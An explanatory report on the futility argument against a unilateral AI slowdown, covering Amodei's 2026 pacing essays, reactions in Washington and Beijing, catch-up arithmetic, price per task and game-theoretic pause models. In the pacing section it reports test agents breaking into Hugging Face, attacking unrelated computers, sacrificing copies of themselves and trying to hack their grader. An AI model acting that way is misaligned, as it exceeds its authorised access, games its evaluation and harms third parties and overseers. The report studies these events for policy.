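# Would Rivals Undercut a Unilateral AI Slowdown? The US-China Race, Price Competition and Token Efficiency

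## What it means to call a slowdown futile

In a unilateral AI slowdown, one country or company slows its AI development without a matching commitment from its rivals. The usual objection, called the futility argument, is that this would achieve nothing because the rivals would continue and take the lead.

In American politics, the rival is China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development (Reuters, cited in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). President Trump made a similar argument, saying "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once told the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk that the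 argument was "absolutely correct", though he was already looking for a way to have both safety rules and a lead. By September 2026, he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

American companies lead at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Staying there takes compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less ground. If each step took ten times the compute of the last, for instance, a lab that gave up half its compute would fall back by about three tenths of a step.

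### The argument in steps

Written out, the futility argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival would not slow down in response.
2. The rival could catch up and pass the leader on its own, without further advances by the leader to draw on.
3. Being overtaken would be worse than the risk that the slowdown avoids.
4. So slowing down gains nothing.

People most often state the premise about the rival's response. "We have geopolitical adversaries; they're not going to not make the technology," Amodei said in an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The premise about catching up gets less attention. People usually picture China moving at the same speed whatever the United States does, which assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress.

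*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the reasoning into a formula. Each of two competing economies cares about

security = own AI capability − ψ × the rival's AI capability,

where ψ is a positive number that expresses how strongly the two compete. A country that pauses while the other goes on ends up less secure than if it had raced. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so both race. But the formula contains no term for an accident, and so nothing in it could ever make a pause worthwhile. The paper's defence is that domination by an opponent is an immediate danger, while misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions) is a prospective one. That is the third premise again, and it needs support from outside the formula.

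Much of that support comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as one country's ability to get the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Some writers expect the sole owner of AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks to gain such an advantage, perhaps even over nuclear-armed states. The paper treats whether this is technically possible as deeply uncertain, but warns that governments may come to fear it anyway. Second place could be permanent if such an advantage is possible, but otherwise a country that falls behind for a year has a serious but repairable problem.

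Eight cases, some current and some historical, put pressure on different premises.

| Case | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| The pacing proposal of September 2026 and the replies from Washington and Beijing | 1: would anyone else slow down? |
| Two formal models of a halt by one country | 1 and 3: how does the rival respond, and how bad must a catastrophe be before halting alone pays? |
| Estimates of Chinese progress behind a slower United States | 2: how fast could China go alone? |
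| AI companies' pledges and pauses | 1, for companies: did competitors carry on? |
| Cheap Chinese models and the customers of American labs | 3: how much revenue is at stake? |
| Token efficiency when the best model stays inside the lab | 2: can a rival make up in efficiency what it lacks in capability? |
| The missile gap and the end of the US biological weapons programme | 1 and 3: did fears about the rival's conduct, and about falling behind, prove right? |
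| The effect of talk about a race | 1: is the rival's speed fixed, or does it respond to the leader's words? |

### Futile, costly, counterproductive

A slowdown is futile if it doesn't reduce risk at all, disadvantageous if the country or company that slows loses some of its lead or revenue, and counterproductive if it increases total risk. People confuse the three and treat evidence of a lost lead or lost revenue as evidence that a slowdown is futile.

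Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei says this delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches. These losses don't show whether the world was safer in those four months, because a lab can lose money without making the world safer.

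Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, make the stronger claim that a slowdown would be counterproductive. Writing after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training, they argue that if China drew level with the United States and did not expect the parity to last, its leaders might see a closing window for a move on Taiwan. They compare this with Japan's decision to attack in 1941. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, use similar reasoning to argue that a country that expects its opponent to leap ahead may prefer to fight before that happens. If either losing a lead or extending one could lead to war, the risk of war alone cannot justify racing.

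If the three premises are true, they support calling a slowdown "counterproductive" better than calling it "futile". Under premise 3, a slowdown avoids some risk but replaces it with a larger one. Someone who accepts the whole argument should say that slowing down adds more risk than it removes, and should be willing to discuss how large each risk is.

### Who slows down, and what exactly slows

A company that slows down alone has closer rivals than a country that does so. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that stops for half a year can therefore expect a domestic competitor to pass it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this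 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. This is why more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down.

A government can bind all its labs at once, so only foreign rivals could undercut its slowdown. This changes how plausible each premise is. For a single company, the first two are easy to believe, because several competitors are close behind and have strong commercial reasons to continue. The third is weak, because being overtaken by another American lab would be a business loss, which is far less serious than conquest. For a country, being overtaken might matter enormously, but it is much less clear that a rival could do it.

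Proposals also differ in what they would slow. The 2023 letter asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Pacing is milder and means advancing capabilities more slowly than one could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says it does not mean halting training, only that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. For example, Anthropic decided to delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

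A release delay keeps a finished model from the public for longer but does not slow development. Elon Musk was referring to this kind of delay when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A delay can keep a dangerous tool from criminals and from competitors who would study it. It does little about dangers that arise inside the lab before release, such as the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, one of the two dangers that prompted Amodei to write. ChinaTalk therefore does not count release delays as pacing.

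### Lag and catch-up time

People often use "gap" for two different measures of how far a follower is behind a leader. Lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Amodei described a lag when he wrote that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to US models 7-10 months older. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today, and estimating it requires a forecast.

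Suppose a single score measures capability. The leader is at 100 and has been gaining 2 points a month, so it was at 88 six months ago. The follower is at 88 now, so its lag is six months. If the follower gains 1.5 points a month, its catch-up time, the time it needs to reach 100, is eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls these two measures the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Using fitted trend lines, it estimates them at about six and eleven months, counting the second from the American model's release.

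The follower's speed may depend on the leader. Knowledge, methods and model outputs pass from leader to follower, a process called diffusion, through many channels, including published research, efficiency methods that others have already proved, training data that sells more cheaply a few months later, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk compares diffusion to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind meets less wind. The channel that gets the most attention is distillation. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as training smaller models to mimic larger ones, and said that Chinese labs use it to make up for their shortage of compute. In practice, a lab sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

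Diffusion also happens through open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run the model. Running Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, still takes a lot of hardware.

If the follower in the example loses what it used to pick up from the leader and slows to 1 point a month, its catch-up time rises from eight months to twelve, while its lag today is still six. If the leader halves its speed to 1 point a month instead of stopping, a follower at 1.5 points a month needs two years to catch up, and a follower at 1 point never does. In that last case the lag can be misleading. It grows from six months to twelve even though the distance stays at 12 points, because the leader now takes a year to cover those 12 points.

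A halt can gain time even if a rival overtakes the leader, so showing that rivals would catch up does not show that nothing would be gained. Suppose serious danger begins at a score of 130, which the leader would reach in 15 months at its old speed. If the leader halts and the follower continues at 1.5 points a month, the follower passes it after eight months and reaches 130 after 28, which is 13 months later than the leader would have. For the halt to gain no time, the follower would have to move at 2.8 points a month or more, faster than the leader did. Real progress does not follow straight lines, and a dangerous system in the hands of a less careful developer might be worse than the same system earlier in the hands of a more careful one.

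### Token prices and cost per task

A rival can also hurt the leader without reaching the frontier, by selling a weaker model for less and taking the revenue that pays for the leader's compute. Whether the weaker model is actually cheaper depends on whether one compares price per token or cost per task. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, usually parts of words, and providers bill by the token. A model is more token-efficient if it needs fewer tokens to complete a given task. Cost per task also accounts for failures. It is the price per token times the tokens used per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

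*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate, R, because a user needs 1/R attempts on average to get one correct result, assuming each attempt succeeds independently of the others. If R is zero, the cost of a correct result is infinite, however cheap the tokens are.

Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
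| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per task | $0.25 | $0.32 |

Model A costs five times as much per token as Model B but less per task. Its token efficiency makes up most of the difference, and its higher success rate makes up the rest. If the maker of B cuts its price from $2 to $1.50, B's cost per task falls to $0.24, making it the better buy even though it is no more capable than before.

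Actual bills are more complicated because providers charge different rates for input, stored ("cached") input and output. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) notes that fewer tokens therefore do not necessarily mean lower cost. Many models also generate reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but never sees. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that these made the small model GPT-5-nano considerably more expensive per query than its very low token price suggests.

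Which model is cheapest also depends on how success is defined. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models on 507 business tasks, twenty times each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at about 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, ranked eighth. But when each model's total cost was divided by the number of tasks it completed in all twenty runs, Astra ranked second and Sol third. A company that can tolerate occasional failures would therefore choose a different model from one that can't, even at the same prices, so some of a slower lab's customers are more likely than others to leave for a cheap rival.

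### Who holds which view

Trump and Johnson hold that racing is necessary. Prasad and Welch make the most careful case for this position. They call the AI race indefinite, meaning that it has no finish line and that what counts is relative position at every moment, as with two hikers fleeing a bear. They make an exception if safety concerns become overwhelming. Anthropic also wants a commanding lead over China, and wants to secure it through tighter controls on chips and distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei, who calls for a slowdown, insists that it must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

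Most campaigners for a pause accept that a halt by one side would fail and want a mutual one, so the futility argument does not apply to their proposal. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China signs too, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that the goal is not for any country to stop alone and fall behind. Goldstein and Salib argue that the case for a truce grows stronger as the gap between rivals shrinks. In their analogy, a runner in a ten-mile race to the death should run if he starts half a mile from the finish, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the state considers losing control of AI harmful enough.

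ChinaTalk argues that the United States, as the leader, can slow down alone and could regulate without waiting for an agreement. The scholar published in Business Standard agrees, arguing that a slower United States would also mean a slower China. Both reject premise 2, though ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to use up a chunk of the American lead.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, deny that there is a race of the kind the argument describes. They point out that one country's use of a model does not leave less of it for others, and they liken the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag and hunters who act alone get a rabbit each. The comparison fits trade and shared safety problems better than it fits military advantage, which is relative. It also supports a unilateral slowdown less than it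 may seem to, because a hunter who goes after the stag while the other hunts rabbits gets nothing. A country that slows down first therefore still needs some reason to expect others to follow.

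## The pacing proposal of September 2026 and the answers from Washington and Beijing

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asks the AI industry to slow down and explains how one company's restraint could spread to its competitors and eventually to China. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so a lab that stopped would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall a great deal if slowing down gave labs an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability and they spent that time on alignment.

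Two things changed his mind. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, which no lab has reached, a model would build the next one without human involvement.

The other was an incident in July involving agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of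 hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Three steps and a budget

Under the plan, companies take in embedded evaluators, democracies coordinate among themselves, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders, from organisations such as the testing group METR, who work inside a lab much as a banking regulator's supervisors work inside a bank. They have nearly the access of an employee, including desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Indian Express. They check whether the lab keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic took this step immediately and on its own. The competitive risk is small because evaluators make it possible to verify a slowdown but do not slow development themselves, so a rival that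 refuses them gains almost nothing. In September, Anthropic had therefore not yet done anything that the futility argument warns against.

Coordination among democracies means common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Rival firms that agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June. Amodei therefore asks for an antitrust waiver, though he thinks regulating every American frontier company would work better. Regulation would also cover "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

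*Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) reports that he describes four levels of agreement with authoritarian governments, from lowest to highest: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, tests of powerful models for acute dangers, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he requires either that each side can verify what the other does or that the agreement is narrow enough that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of development is much harder to get because it would create an enormous incentive to cheat.

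Amodei also thinks the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasoning that Chinese developers would run the alignment risks American companies are trying to prevent and, if they came through those, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore accepts premise 3 of the futility argument, that being overtaken would be worse than the risk a slowdown avoids, at least for any slowdown longer than the lead.

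He also wants to lengthen the lead. His proposals include limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better from theft, and countering smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad and unauthorised distillation.

Under this plan, if Chinese labs keep their present pace, American labs can delay a given capability only for as long as their lead lasts before China gets there first. In November, Amodei put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, as Freedom Bunker reports. He wants a year or two, so even a 12-month lead covers only the low end, and the rest has to come from Chinese agreement or a longer lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts the lead that tighter chip controls and a stop to distillation could secure at 12 to 24 months, the same amount of time Amodei hopes to gain. American labs could also delay longer if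 Chinese labs slowed whenever American ones did, but that needs a separate calculation.

### Support from the labs, refusal from Washington

The heads of three rival labs backed Amodei within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman matched only the promise to let evaluators in, the one step that does not slow development, and Musk named no policy.

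Trump rejected the proposal on 13 September, speaking to reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland. According to the op-ed in The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Johnson ruled out a moratorium on 15 September. Qi, citing Reuters, reports that he also said AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important and "nothing else would matter" if China led.

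These answers differ more than they seem to. Johnson argued against a moratorium, which Amodei does not want either. They disagree about self-regulation, which Amodei does not trust as a complete solution. Bessent and Amodei hold similar views on China, and the essay cites Bessent on the danger of a Chinese lead. Only Trump rejected both Amodei's account of the problem and his proposed solution. Trump's administration still moved some way towards that solution later. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

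Think tanks in Washington considered the same trade-off. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected expert assessments of the labs' new commitments. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed competition with China and the concern that fears of extinction may overshadow more immediate threats.

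### Suspicion in Beijing, and a dialogue

A commentary in China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Alberto wrongly attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei's stance came from commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

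Qi's article, published in the same newspaper on 16 September, quotes three more experts. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

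None of the three, as quoted, disputed what had happened in July or said what China would do if American labs slowed down. Premise 1 depends on how China would respond. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun came closest to an official position on 14 September. He called for open and inclusive development and warned against fear-mongering and confrontation, but neither offered restraint nor ruled it out.

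American and Chinese teams were already discussing AI during trade consultations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 25 September, around Trump's summit with Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

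By 11 November Bessent described the dialogue as established and the incident channel as still being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to take this further in Shenzhen, at Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

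Nothing on that agenda would slow AI development. The dialogue remains below the second of Amodei's four levels because it covers sharing advice on tests rather than requiring them. Still, the two governments agreed within two weeks to warn each other about accidents, even though both had reacted badly to his essay. For Premise 1 to hold, they would also have to refuse any limit on speed, and neither appears to have proposed one to the other.

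### Part 2: a speed limit and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turns to legislation. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". Instead he proposed five principles for a law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out in detail:

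1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as at release, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
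4. A company that has built a much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds.

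The waiting period limits AI-driven AI research, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would matter more as automation advances. If a new generation takes six months to build, a lab that waits 90 days cannot use its best model for half of that time, but its staff can keep working with the older one. If AI cut the work to one month, the wait would be three times as long as the work and would largely determine the pace of development. The rule is therefore least burdensome now, while full recursive self-improvement is still out of reach.

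Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. On China, Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and argues that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary on his blog thezvi.

Anthropic's six-week delay, detailed in Part 2, is a unilateral slowdown in the strict sense. Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, will start in January instead of November. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.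 It has also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, Diario TI reports.

Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was therefore wrong, though not by much. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a lab with competitors so close behind. That is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period, at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to require. He presents the company's measures as experiments, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one pledge to pause, so the measures may not last. Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

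The evaluators have also had less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz, who praised the original commitment, writes that labs are not giving them full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. Limited access weakens outside verification, which the rest of the plan relies on because a rival has little reason to match a slowdown that no outsider can confirm.

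Critics disagreed over whether Part 2 went too far or did too little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

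### Slowing down while pulling ahead

Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to extend its lead at the same time. The two goals are compatible in principle, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But the measures that extend the lead create a diplomatic problem, because they target China, whose agreement he eventually needs.

Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but he concedes that it did not examine political leaders. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, takes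 this as evidence that Amodei is promoting an AI Cold War.

Like Goldstein and Salib, Bauschard thinks a country about to be left far behind might strike first. He fears that China might go beyond refusing to talk and move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. In discussing safety, Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but in discussing China, he assumes the same systems will obey the state that built them. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. But a state that loses control of its AI gains no military dominance from it, so the danger of losing control and the danger of Chinese dominance cannot simply be added together.

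The op-ed in The New Indian Express criticizes the chip controls, citing a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a chip shortage does not make it stop. The op-ed also criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

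Amodei's defenders reply that a large lead makes cooperation easier. *2028* claims that labs in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper testing, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, because a lab that is a year ahead can test for an extra month and keep its lead. *2028* also claims that the United States can engage China on safety most productively when it has a great advantage. Amodei similarly expects a lead that widens over the next three to five years to create room for negotiation.

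The claim about negotiation is weaker. Amodei's own model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War strategic arms talks that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969, when the Soviet missile force was drawing level with the American one. Goldstein and Salib likewise expect the case for a truce to grow stronger as the gap shrinks. Amodei also fears a catastrophic swarm within six to 12 months, so the stronger bargaining position could arrive years after the danger. To help in time, a slowdown has to use some of the lead that American labs already have.

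Verification is a problem whichever side is ahead. SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. According to The New Indian Express' op-ed, a data centre training a successor model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. A speed limit between countries would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese and American labs, and it would be hard to get a government to accept them while trying to cut off its supply of chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argued in June that a system which leaves out large parts of the world will struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy.

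Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If China is the only obstacle, the answer should be yes. But in Part 2 Amodei also objects to a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes AI can be built safely, so he might oppose one even if China agreed to it.

### Anthropic's own interest

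Anthropic filed a draft for a share offering in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and went public on Nasdaq in November. The September essay therefore appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also objects to the comparison with banking, where supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The call in Part 2 for regulators who can block a model partly answers that objection.

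The American Conservative's article describes the plan as a cartel in which costly rules protect established companies from newcomers. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The law would exempt smaller companies, including the typical start-up, but a newcomer would face the full cost once it reached the frontier, where it would begin to threaten Anthropic.

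Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would serve Anthropic's interests by hurting its Chinese competitors and protecting its revenue. Its delayed training run and 14-day wait set it back against OpenAI and Google, so they are better evidence that Amodei means what he says. Investors did not seem alarmed by them. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day he announced the delay, Actualno reports, although they had just been through a volatile first week of trading.

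## Two formal models of a halt by one country

Amodei assumes that the United States can slow down for about as long as its lead lasts, while his opponents in Washington doubt that it can safely slow down at all. Two preprints from 2026 replace these assumptions with explicit models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, examines when stopping serves a country's own interest and lets the rival choose its response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the rival never slows down and calculates how long a leader that halts stays ahead.

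### When stopping alone pays

In Roussel and colleagues' game, two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant mental work. One of them eventually builds it. If the system is safe, the builder gets a payoff of 1 and the other country gets 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (winning brings nothing extra) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the system escapes control, both countries lose C. If C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

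A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. A country that pauses and wins has none. But racing also makes winning more likely. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap, which combines such things as compute, research progress and GDP, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With no gap the leader's chance is 50%, and more uncertainty pulls it back towards 50% for any given gap. If only the leader pauses, Δ in the formula shrinks by 0.15. If only the follower pauses, it grows by 0.15.

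Suppose that the gap is 0.2, σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything and C is 2. The leader then wins 88% of the time if both race, and still wins 62% of the time if it pauses alone. The paper's payoff formula gives these results, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

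The leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does (0.88 against 0.53, and 0.51 against 0.45), and the follower does better by racing whatever the leader does. So the leader pauses, the follower races, and neither gains by switching. The paper calls this outcome Subversion. The futility argument is about this situation, but the halt still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only a win by the follower is now dangerous and the follower wins 38% of the time. The leader's chance of winning falls by 26 percentage points, but its payoff is still higher than if it had raced.

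The game has three other outcomes, and which one occurs depends on C and on the gap. For the same σ and W:

| Outcome | What the countries do | C, with a gap of 0.2 | C, with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.4 | below 1.6 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | 1.4 to 3.6 | does not occur |
| Trust | Each does what it expects the other to do | does not occur | 1.6 to 8.9 |
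| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 3.6 | above 8.9 |

A country with no lead would therefore stop while its rival raced only if it considered losing control almost nine times as bad as winning is good. With a lead of 0.2, 1.4 times as bad is enough.

The same lead makes the follower less willing to pause. With no gap, it would join a pause once C passed 1.6, but when it is 0.2 behind, C has to reach 3.6. A follower that pauses has little chance of winning, so racing is worth more to it. The criticism of chip controls in The New Indian Express rests on this result. In this game, Amodei's chip controls would make it easier for Washington to decide to slow down and harder for Beijing.

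A less hostile contest makes it easier for both sides to stop. If the loser keeps some benefit, so that W is 0.7 instead of 1, the cost at which two equal countries could agree to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because a country that isn't sure anyone can win the race has less reason to take risks to win it.

In the game, "pausing" means that somebody still builds superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk. That is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium, and it may make pausing look better than it is. The 15% figure is also open to question because it is a judgement. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, while forecasts of human extinction often centre on 5%.

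Replacing 15% with 5% makes a joint pause harder, as expected, but makes a unilateral pause easier. Two equal countries then need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before they could agree to pause, while one of them would pause alone at a C of 5.2 instead of 8.9. A unilateral pause gets easier because the same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a country gains from it. A safer race is therefore also a slower one, and a country that stays out of it falls less far behind. In reality, the danger and the speed gain could vary separately.

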